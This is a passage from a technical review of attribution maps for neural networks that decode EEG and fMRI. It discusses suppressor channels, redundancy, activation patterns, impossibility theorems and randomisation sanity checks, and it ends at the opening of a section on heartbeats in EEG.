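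A mismatch with known physiology is also ambiguous, because the network may be using an artefact or the attribution method may have failed. For example, Širca and colleagues could not tell whether BrainOmni's diffuse maps reflected the network's strategy or the way its architecture disrupts attribution.

### Is plausibility necessary?

When Širca and colleagues call plausibility necessary, they mean necessary for trustworthy decoding, which is a claim about networks. A faithful map need not be plausible, because a faithful map of a network that classifies by eye movements looks implausible. Researchers who rejected every implausible map would discard this one and try other methods until one produced a peak over C3 and C4. They would then miss the network's reliance on eye movements, the kind of problem that comparing maps with physiology is good at finding.

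Even for networks, calling plausibility necessary assumes that physiologists already know every useful signal. A network trained on thousands of hours of recordings might detect a real brain signal that nobody has described, and its map would look implausible until someone confirmed the discovery. Researchers have not agreed on a biomarker for depression, so there is little agreed physiology for a map to match. Where the physiology is well established, it is easier to defend the weaker rule that an implausible map is a reason to investigate the network before relying on it.

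The frontal relevance on motor imagery should be investigated before it is judged, because it has more than one possible explanation. The networks may use eye movements to guess the imagined hand, which would make them unreliable for people who keep their eyes still. Or they may use the frontal electrodes to subtract blinks from the signal at C3 and C4, which would be a sensible way to clean up the recording. The frontal electrodes affect the output under both strategies, so a faithful map can show frontal relevance in either case.

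## Why a plausible map does not show what the model depends on

A topographic map with frontal relevance does not show whether a network exploits eye activity or removes it. Readers also make such maps harder to interpret by using them to answer three questions at once: where on the head the task signal appears, where a small change in the recording would change the output, and which channels the model's accuracy relies on. The first answer is a fact about the recordings, but the other two are facts about one trained model, and we can't work them out from physiology. All three answers can differ, even in a network that works well.

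### A channel that carries only noise

Suppose a person imagines moving the right hand ($s = +1$) or the left hand ($s = -1$). A channel over the motor cortex records $x_1 = s + n$, where $n$ is noise from the eyes. The noise is unrelated to the imagined hand and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. A channel on the forehead records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. (In real EEG, the imagined movement would change the strength of a rhythm rather than the voltage itself, but the argument is the same.) A model that decides by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the noise cancels and leaves $s$.

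Now keep the trained model as it is and destroy one channel at a time:

| Input to the trained model | Quantity whose sign decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels intact | $s$ | 100% |
| $x_2$ set to zero | $s + n$ | 69.1% |
| $x_2$ replaced by an independent draw $n'$ of equal variance | $s + n - n'$ | 63.8% |
| $x_1$ set to zero | $-n$ | 50% |

With $x_2$ set to zero, the noise in $x_1$ no longer cancels. Its standard deviation is 2, and the model errs when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1/2) = 0.691$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing $x_2$ with an independent draw adds more noise, which raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ and lowers the accuracy to $\Phi(1/2.83) = 0.638$.

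The forehead channel is a suppressor. On its own it predicts the hand no better than chance, and its covariance with $s$ is zero, yet removing it lowers the model's accuracy by 31 percentage points. A map that gave 1 to the motor channel and 0 to the forehead channel would match physiology perfectly but would not show this dependence. The plain gradient gives the motor channel 1 and the forehead channel −1, which look equally strong once the software takes absolute values. Gradient times input gives them average absolute scores of about 1.8 and 1.6.

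Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, begin with an example of the same structure, in which the noise could be a heartbeat. Their next example also separates sensitivity from reliance. The class means are +1.5 and −1.5 in channel $x_1$ and identical in $x_2$. The noise in $x_2$ is weaker than the noise in $x_1$ and negatively correlated with it, so the best linear classifier has to scale $x_2$ up to cancel the noise, and decides by the sign of $x_1 + 2x_2$. Their means and covariances imply the following:

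| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the task signal? (difference between class means) | 3 | 0 |
| Where is the output sensitive? (slope) | 1 | 2 |
| What does accuracy rely on? (points lost from 99.0% when the channel is set to zero) | 49 | 6 |

The output is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, but the accuracy depends about eight times as much on $x_1$ as on $x_2$. Part of this disagreement comes from units. If an amplifier recorded $x_2$ ten times larger, a retrained classifier would need only a tenth of the weight on $x_2$. The output's sensitivity to $x_2$ would shrink tenfold, but the accuracy would depend on $x_2$ as much as before.

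A time interval can also act as a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that separates brain responses to a stimulus from resting activity by subtracting the signal before the stimulus from the signal after it. Both intervals get large weights, although the earlier one cannot contain a response to the stimulus. An attribution map of a P300 network could therefore show high scores before the flash without any fault in the network or the attribution method.

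### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues explain these examples by distinguishing forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how sources produce the recordings, as the volume-conduction equation $x(t) = A\,s(t) + n(t)$ does. A backward model, such as a classifier, estimates a source from the recordings, $\hat{s} = w^\top x$. Each column of $A$, which they call an activation pattern, gives the strength of one source at each channel. The weights $w$ specify how to combine the channels to extract the source, and good weights depend on the noise as much as on the signal.

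For a linear classifier with one output, they prove that the matching activation pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry is the covariance between one channel and the model's output, scaled by the variance of the output. In the forehead example,

$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

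so the pattern correctly places the task signal in the motor channel alone.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels in a grid. The data were 10 per cent task signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent other noise. The weights of an unregularised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalising large weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting, raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. But every classifier still put large weights on a corner of the grid where only the distractor was active. The activation patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

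They also analysed five minutes of real EEG from a person resting with closed eyes, and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm. According to the activation patterns, two came from the motor system and three from the back of the head, but the weights were largest at central electrodes for all five. Someone who mistook the weights for a map of the signal would find it plausible that all five components were sensorimotor rhythms, and would be wrong about three of them.

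Activation patterns are a better choice than attribution maps for locating brain signals, but they describe the recordings, not what the model depends on. Haufe and colleagues show that for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the weights drop out of the formula for the activation pattern. The pattern is then proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label, which anyone could compute without training a model.

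With a weaker model, the pattern can mislead about the recordings too. For example, a model that ignores the forehead channel and decides by the sign of $x_1$ has weights (1, 0), and the formula gives the pattern (1, 0.8). The forehead channel holds no task signal and the model does not use it, but it gets 0.8 because it covaries with the eye noise that remains in the model's output. Haufe and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend checking how accurately the model decodes before interpreting its pattern.

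The formula does not apply to non-linear models such as deep networks, for which Haufe and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts each channel from the model's output. For EEG rhythms, the researcher would also have to choose a suitable feature. The phase of an ongoing mu rhythm varies from trial to trial, so the voltage at C3 may have almost no covariance with the imagined hand even when the strength of the rhythm differs clearly between hands. Squaring the signal to measure its strength solves that problem but loses the simple linear relation between sources and sensors.

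### Should a map show suppressor channels?

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues have since extended the argument from classifier weights to attribution methods used on deep networks. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that gradient-based methods, LRP and SHAP, among others, failed to exclude suppressors in simulated data. (SHAP scores an input by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other inputs.) *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores exactly for a two-input problem and shows that several methods give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the inputs are correlated.

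The 2023 paper describes this as a problem for faithfulness metrics too, because researchers often treat them as a gold standard and a substitute for correctness. The objection is sound if correctness means association with the label. A test that rewards a map for finding what the model uses will reward a high score on the forehead channel, and a neuroscientist who reads that score as brain activity will be wrong.

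*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains that when a feature scores highly, the model may be using it to predict the label, or may only be removing its influence from other features, in which case the feature is a suppressor. Attribution methods that give scores to suppressors cannot distinguish these cases, so they can't settle questions about confounding. Frontal relevance on motor imagery is ambiguous in this way.

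The model uses the forehead channel as a suppressor, so a map that gave the channel zero would misdescribe the model. That mistake could matter a good deal to someone building a device. If the forehead electrode fails and records zeros, accuracy drops to 69.1 per cent. If the cap shifts so that the electrode picks up half as much of the eye signal, half the noise stays in the difference and accuracy drops to 84.1 per cent. Someone relying on the activation pattern would not foresee either failure, because the pattern assigns the channel a value of zero. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction between aims. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function originates, while a brain-computer interface has to extract a mental state accurately, using whatever channels help.

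A high score on a channel without brain signal can be correct and useful as long as nobody reads it as a claim about the brain. To interpret the score, a researcher also needs to know how the channel is associated with the label. If the model relies strongly on a channel that has no association with the label, this suggests that the channel is a suppressor. If the association is clear, the channel carries task information, though that information may still come from the eyes. The distinction is rarely this clear in scalp recordings, because volume conduction spreads some of the signal to most channels. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields.

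### Channels that carry the same information

Redundancy causes the opposite mismatch, in which a channel carries the task signal but the model does not use it. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, record exactly the same signal $u$. One model uses only $x_1$, another averages the two, and a third computes $2x_1 - x_2$. All three output $u$ on every recording, so their accuracy is identical, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). A map that highlights both electrodes equally is physiologically plausible, but it is faithful only to the model that averages them.

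Volume conduction makes neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signal, though never exactly the same, so training may settle on any of many nearly equivalent solutions. Removing one of these electrodes may also leave the model's performance unchanged, which is why region ablation has to remove neighbours together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking is one that orders every pair of features, which is different from the completeness of integrated gradients.

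The core of the proof assumes only that there are equally good models that use the features in opposite orders. Suppose one model depends more on C3 than on its neighbour, and another depends more on the neighbour. A faithful ranking must match the model it describes, so it differs between the two, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A tie would not resolve the conflict, because a complete ranking must place one feature above the other.

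Each requirement can be relaxed. A researcher can give up stability by publishing a separate map for each trained network, or give up completeness by treating neighbouring electrodes as tied, which in practice means reporting regions. For scalp EEG, ties seem the better choice, since few claims about the brain depend on the difference between two adjacent electrodes. The theorem also doesn't imply that maps will vary wildly in practice. There may be equally good models that training seldom reaches, which would fit the finding by Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues that repeated training gave nearly identical patterns. But a map that repeats from run to run shows only that training is consistent, and the network may still leave many informative electrodes unused.

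### Nine methods on fMRI data

Some of the clearest evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge comes from earlier work on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared nine attribution methods on three datasets. In the first, 44 people moved a hand, a foot or the tongue. In the second, 44 people viewed faces, bodies, places or tools during a memory task. In the third, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or thought about a romantic rejection.

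For each dataset, Thomas and colleagues trained a three-dimensional convolutional network ten times, keeping a fifth of the people aside for testing. The networks decoded well, with average test accuracies of 96.2 per cent for movement, 77.8 per cent for the images and 89.3 per cent for heat and rejection.

They judged plausibility, which they call alignment with other empirical evidence, by comparing the attribution maps with two references. The first was a standard analysis of the same recordings with a general linear model, which tests each voxel separately for an association with the mental state. The second came from NeuroQuery, a tool that uses 13,459 published studies to predict brain activity for a phrase such as "face perception". They measured agreement by mutual information, which is how much knowing one map reduces uncertainty about the other, instead of judging it by eye.

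To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, in growing numbers up to half the brain, and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. If a map is faithful, removing a small number should be enough. Finally, they compared each map with maps from a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its maps for these two networks should differ from the original map.

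| Method | Aligned with other evidence | Faithful | Depends on learned weights and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
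| LRP | No | Yes | No |

The verdicts compare each method with the others. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and DeepLift SHAP averages this comparison over many reference inputs.

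No method did well on both alignment and faithfulness. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), calls the more faithful explanations "biologically less plausible". That version used only the general linear model as a reference. The later version added the meta-analysis, which did not change the ordering.

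Thomas and colleagues explain the conflict by redundancy. A mental state often activates a large cluster of correlated voxels, and a network can decode the state from a few of them. A faithful map highlights only those few voxels, while the general linear model finds the whole cluster. When people viewed faces, for example, nearly all the methods highlighted the brain's face area. The general linear model also found activity in several temporal and parietal regions. The gradient-based maps mostly included these regions, while the maps from integrated gradients, DeepLift and LRP left them out.

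This explanation fits the maps, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Thomas and colleagues did not check whether the missing regions were redundant for the network, for instance by training it on those regions alone. Another possible explanation is that the faithfulness test sets voxels to zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of exactly that change. Gradient times input also differs from the plain gradient only in the multiplication and in keeping the sign, yet it fell in the opposite group on both criteria. The results for the nine methods are therefore closer to a single comparison, between slopes and estimates of contribution, than to nine independent pieces of evidence for a general trade-off.

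A different test reverses the ranking. Nielsen and colleagues judged maps of image classifiers by adding a scaled-down copy of the map to the image and measuring the loss of accuracy. The plain gradient did best, as expected, because it gives the direction in which the output changes fastest for small steps. Both studies call their measure faithfulness, but this test measures the model's sensitivity to small changes, whereas setting voxels to zero measures how much the model relies on them. Nielsen and colleagues also found that training a network to resist noise could make its maps look more plausible without making them more faithful.

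To understand a network's decisions, Thomas and colleagues favour methods that compare the input with a reference, especially DeepLift SHAP, the only method that was both faithful and clearly dependent on what the network had learned. They favour gradient-based methods for understanding how the brain represents a mental state, because those maps agree best with other evidence.

The first recommendation from Thomas and colleagues follows from their results if the reader wants to know what the model relies on. The second is harder to accept, because if the standard is agreement with the general linear model, a researcher could simply run that model. Gradients also do not always find brain signals. In the forehead example, the gradient scores the noise channel as highly as the motor channel. Thomas and colleagues do advise comparing any attribution map with a standard analysis, and they suggest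 simpler models for many studies of this size.

Volume conduction makes scalp EEG at least as redundant as fMRI, which gives some reason to expect a similar conflict between plausibility and faithfulness in EEG. However, fMRI networks work with tens of thousands of voxels, while EEG networks often work with fewer than a hundred channels. Whatever causes the conflict, the study shows that a researcher who picks the attribution method with the most plausible maps may pick one of the less faithful ones.

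### What the impossibility results rule out

Suppressors and redundancy are properties of the recordings, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that holds even when the inputs are independent. The limit applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

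For example, let $f$ be a function of one input, with $f(0) = 0$ at the baseline and $f(1) = 1$ at the actual input. Completeness forces the input's score to be 1. But $f$ could climb steadily from 0 to 1, reach 1 early and stay flat, or climb to 2 halfway and be falling steeply when the input reaches 1. The same score is therefore compatible with an output that rises, stays flat or falls when the input increases slightly.

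The general theorem concerns questions about a model's behaviour when one feature moves within a set range around its actual value. Would a slightly stronger signal at this channel raise the score for "left hand"? Does the output respond to this channel at all? Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who has two candidate answers and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution scores. They prove that

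$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity has its statistical meaning, the worst-case probability of recognising the second answer when it is true, and specificity is the same for the first. A coin flip achieves equality, so in the worst case no way of reading the scores beats guessing. The proof builds a model that behaves in any chosen way near the input and still receives any chosen score, by adjusting its behaviour further away.

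The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question, as an all-zero baseline does when the actual signal is well away from zero. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

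A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution score disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

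The image result may be too pessimistic for topographic maps. Each feature was a single pixel, which corresponds to one EEG channel at one instant. Nobody bases a claim about the brain on a single such point, and a topographic map sums attributions over hundreds of time points. The experiments did not include neural recordings, so it is unknown how far the failure persists after summing.

The theorem also largely does not apply to questions about removal. If a researcher asks what happens when a channel is set to zero, and zero is the baseline, the range in question includes the baseline and the first assumption fails. In the one-input example, the score of 1 is exactly the drop in output when the input goes from 1 to 0. With several interacting inputs this match is not guaranteed, as the product $x_1x_2$ showed, but integrated gradients can still be informative about reliance while failing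 on sensitivity. The theorem does not automatically extend to LRP or Grad-CAM either, because they do not in general satisfy both conditions. They need to be tested separately, since falling outside the theorem is not evidence in their favour.

Bilodeau and colleagues name two approaches that do work for non-linear models. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a change in a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than $L$ times the input, and we want to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. They show that $n$ random queries succeed with probability

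$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting a response to one feature. For ten features that may act in any combination, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries, and it grows exponentially from there. An exhaustive search over 64 electrodes is therefore out of reach. Ablating a region takes far fewer runs because the researcher fixes the change in advance, such as replacing the signal at every central electrode, and the answer holds for that change only.

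## Tests where the right answer is known

For an ordinary recording, nobody knows which channels a trained network uses, so there is no known answer to compare its attribution map with. Researchers have found three ways to supply one. They can simulate recordings with an informative signal at a known place and time, then score whether the map finds it. They can scramble the network's weights or its training labels, which should change the map. Or they can choose a task for which physics determines the most useful channel, such as detecting heartbeats in EEG.

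### Planting a signal in simulated EEG

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve attribution methods on simulated recordings. Their literature search in November 2021 found almost 6,000 papers that applied neural networks to EEG, but only 33 that used a method to explain the network. The most common method was the plain gradient, called saliency.

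They produced the data with a simulation toolbox called SEREEGA. They chose points in a model of the head, assigned a signal to each, and let the toolbox compute the voltages that would arrive at 62 scalp electrodes. Other sources, scattered over the brain's surface, supplied background noise. With one-second recordings of this kind they set up three tasks:

- In the timing task, four classes of brief voltage deflection differed in when they occurred (around 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds), in polarity or in source location.
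- In the frequency task, a burst of rhythm fell into one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- In the location task, the signals came from either the left or the right hemisphere.

For each task they trained a network with six convolutional layers at five levels of noise. At the lowest level, the noise had about twice the power of the signal, and the networks classified 98 to 99.5 per cent of test recordings correctly. At the highest level, the noise had 200 times the power of the signal, and accuracy fell to 74 per cent for timing (chance was 25 per cent), 72 per cent for location (chance 50) and 42 per cent for frequency (chance 25).

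For timing and frequency, they scored each map by the share of its total that fell inside the planted signal:

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

Volume conduction carries the planted signal to every electrode, so "inside" refers only to time. The measure for location was cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the map's scores are proportional to the signal's strength at each electrode.

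A map that carries no information would score higher on some of these measures than on others. A deflection lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a map that spread its scores evenly over the whole second would get only 0.05 to 0.1 on timing. A burst lasts 400 to 600 milliseconds, so the same map would get about 0.5 on frequency, just below Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's threshold of 0.55 for counting a method as sensitive. The frequency task can't test whether a map identifies the right frequency, because a map of channels and time points has no frequency axis. A flat map can also get a high cosine similarity, such as 0.94 when the planted signal reaches four electrodes with strengths 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

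The table gives their verdicts on ten of the methods. Its last column comes from the randomisation tests they ran on the same networks. Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Map changed after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift, LRP, gradient times input | Good | Good | Good | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Good | Yes |
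| Guided Grad-CAM | Good | Good | Poor | Mostly |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Good | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | No |
| LayerCAM | Good | Poor | Good | No |
| Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM | Poor | Poor | Good | No |

DeepLift performed best on timing and frequency, followed closely by LRP and gradient times input. In a ReLU network like this one, LRP and gradient times input produce nearly the same attributions, and so does DeepLift if the network has no bias terms. The success of all three is therefore closer to one result than to three independent ones. Integrated gradients was not among the twelve methods tested.

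Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM scored highest on location, but Grad-CAM's score dropped faster than the others' as noise grew. Grad-CAM's high score also depends on the network, which, unlike EEGNet, kept the electrodes separate until its last convolutional layer.

Some of the misses may come from the networks rather than the maps. Only the planted signal separates the classes, so a network with 99 per cent accuracy must use some of it, but not necessarily all. It could detect a widespread deflection from a few electrodes, and a faithful map would then match the full pattern poorly. A network with four classes could also learn to recognise three of them and choose the fourth when it finds none of those. At the highest noise level, the frequency network was wrong more often than right, so a map that misses the burst may correctly reflect that the network missed it too.

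The location score would also penalize a map that faithfully showed a suppressor channel, because it uses the source's activation pattern as the correct answer.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The randomisation tests come from image recognition. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that several attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The EEG equivalent would be a plot of signal strength at each electrode, which would be identical for every network.

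"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. A second test compares the original maps with those from a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. A map that hardly changes in this second test can't explain how the inputs relate to the true labels.

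On images, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. When they did, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When absolute values were used instead, the correlation stayed high and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible.

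A method can pass the randomisation test on signed scores even when the map that readers see would fail it. Suppose a method gives four electrodes the scores 3, −3, 1 and −1 for the trained network, and 3, 3, 1 and 1 after randomisation. The correlation between the two maps is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1. Researchers who draw topographic maps from absolute values, as Širca and colleagues do, would publish the same picture for both networks.

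On simulated EEG, the plain gradient located the planted signals well, but its maps stayed similar after either kind of scrambling. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal conclude that the most popular method in their field is not specific to the class or the model. They suggest that gradients are affected by saturation and by ReLU units that output only zeros. This would explain why a gradient misses the signal, but not why its maps find the signal and then stay similar when the weights change.

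The treatment of signs may be part of the reason. Captum, one of the two software packages they used, returns absolute values for saliency by default but keeps the signs for gradient times input and DeepLift. If they kept that default, they compared unsigned maps from one method with signed maps from the others. The shuffled labels may also be part of the reason. To memorise them, a network needs something that differs between recordings, and the planted signal is an obvious candidate because its strength and timing are random. The gradient could then be large at the planted signal in both networks because both networks use it.

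The plain gradient gave a similar result on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from the body's surface. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 convolutional networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, on more than 870,000 ECGs and applied twelve attribution methods. They then randomised one of the networks layer by layer. For most methods, the maps lost all correlation with the originals, but maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation stayed partly correlated throughout. This study also used Captum, so the same question about signs arises.

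Taken together with the fMRI study by Thomas and colleagues, these experiments give no method a stable verdict except perhaps Grad-CAM:

| Did the map change enough? | Images | fMRI | Simulated EEG | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Gradient times input | Only with signs kept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

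The result of a sanity check seems to depend as much on the task as on the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment on images that each contain a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one.

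### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would pass perfectly and explain nothing. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. For maps $A$ and $B$ it includes the factor

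$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two noisy maps have a covariance near zero and so a similarity near zero, which counts as a pass. The test thus favours noisy methods, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks are often noisy.

A faithful map may also stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomised. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the early layers and $g$ for the later ones. If $\phi$ ignores an electrode, the output can't depend on it even after $g$ is randomised, so a faithful map must keep that electrode's score at zero. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs after randomising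 a single layer still correlated clearly with the original outputs. When a network's behaviour changes little, its map should change little too. Transformers such as LaBraM also have skip connections, so their maps will probably stay somewhat similar when only some layers are randomised.

Randomisation results are a poor guide to which method best shows what a network relies on. On images, guided backpropagation and LRP changed less under randomisation than gradient-based methods did, yet removing the regions they picked out reduced performance more. In ECG networks, SmoothGrad was one of three methods that kept some correlation after randomisation, while Grad-CAM lost it. But when Arends and colleagues replaced the 30 per cent of data points that SmoothGrad ranked highest, the networks could no longer distinguish the diagnoses, and the area under the ROC curve fell to about 0.5. When they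 did the same for Grad-CAM, it was still 0.92.

Arends and colleagues also compared the maps of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation ranged from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. The networks all performed well, so some of this variation may come from real differences in what they learned. Either way, the variation is a problem for a researcher who wants to learn about the heart from one network's map.

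### From convolutional networks to foundation models

Both 2026 foundation-model studies that draw LRP maps rely on the 2023 simulation to justify their methods. Širca and colleagues cite it as evidence that LRP and gradient times input pass randomisation tests on EEG and recover the true spatial pattern. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues list as a limitation that the comparison did not include transformers.

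This caution is justified because the 2023 networks had no attention layers, so the result did not test the LRP rules for attention. In the location task, the one closest to a topographic map, LRP and gradient times input did well but scored below Grad-CAM and several of its variants. The simulation gives some reason to try LRP on a transformer, but it can't show that the resulting map is right.

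Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, did run a simulation on foundation models. Their method converts a map over electrodes into a map over frequencies or over locations in the brain. Let $z$ be the activity of the brain sources at one moment and $W$ the matrix that projects it to the electrodes, so that $x = Wz$. If electrode $j$ has the score $\mathcal{A}^x_j$, source $i$ gets

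$$\mathcal{A}^z_i = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{\mathcal{A}^x_j}{x_j}$$

For gradient times input, dividing a score by the signal $x_j$ gives the slope for that electrode. By the chain rule, the sum is then the slope of the output with respect to source $i$, and multiplying it by $z_i$ gives the source's contribution. The total score stays the same as long as $Wz$ reproduces $x$ exactly. For frequencies, the Fourier transform provides an exact $W$. For sources, $z$ must be estimated, here at more than 5,500 locations from 32 electrodes, and many source patterns would fit the same recording. Shama and colleagues used sLORETA, a standard estimator.

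One simulation had four classes, each with a rhythm in a different frequency band, and 100 five-second recordings per class. The rhythm came from a random place in the brain, so its location had nothing to do with the label. All five networks, including LaBraM and CBraMod, classified at least 99.5 per cent of recordings correctly. The band with the highest total attribution score was the right one in 94 to 100 per cent of cases.

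To score location, they took the top 5 per cent of source scores, computed their centre of mass and checked which of five brain regions it fell in. These are the percentages that matched the true region:

| Network | LRP | Integrated gradients | DeepLift | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 61.3 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| AttentionBaseNet | 65.5 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| LaBraM | – | 69.2 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
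| CBraMod | – | 67.0 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| LUNA | – | 64.8 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The gaps are there because the researchers found no stable LRP software for the three pre-trained transformers. Spatial accuracy averaged 64 per cent across the 17 combinations, and the 69.2 per cent given in the abstract is the best of them. Chance is 20 per cent if all regions are equally likely. The centre of mass was typically about 3 centimetres from the true source. This is a respectable result, especially as they made the test more realistic by using different head models to simulate the recordings and to project the scores back.

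It is less clear how much of the result comes from the networks. The formula multiplies each source's slope by its estimated activity $z_i$, and each recording had one planted source. If a network responded equally to every part of the brain, the map would still peak wherever sLORETA found the most activity. The similar scores of five very different networks would fit this explanation, but they would also fit five faithful maps, since each network has to detect the rhythm wherever it occurs. A comparison with sLORETA's estimate alone, or with the map of a random network, could distinguish these explanations, but Shama and colleagues report neither.

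They then used real recordings from 124 people with epilepsy whose seizures begin in one area. The networks had learned only to tell seizure from non-seizure. The researchers compared the highest-scoring region in the first 30 seconds of each seizure with the onset region in the patient's clinical notes. The two regions matched about half the time, a rate the researchers describe as comparable to that of methods trained specifically to find the onset.

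Here the 20 per cent chance level would be too low. The onset was in the right posterior region in 45 of the 124 patients, so always guessing that region would be right for 36 per cent of them. The notes also record where a seizure began, while the network only had to detect that one was happening, which it could do from any region the seizure had reached within those 30 seconds. A map could therefore be faithful and still disagree with the notes, or agree with them while showing only signal strength. The comparison is therefore another check of plausibility, even though the simulation before it had a known answer.

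### A heartbeat in the EEG

Simulated EEG is much simpler than real EEG. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal acknowledge that their simulated data lacked many of the artefacts in real recordings. Tests on these data therefore can't show whether an attribution method would reveal that a network relies on eye movements or muscle activity.

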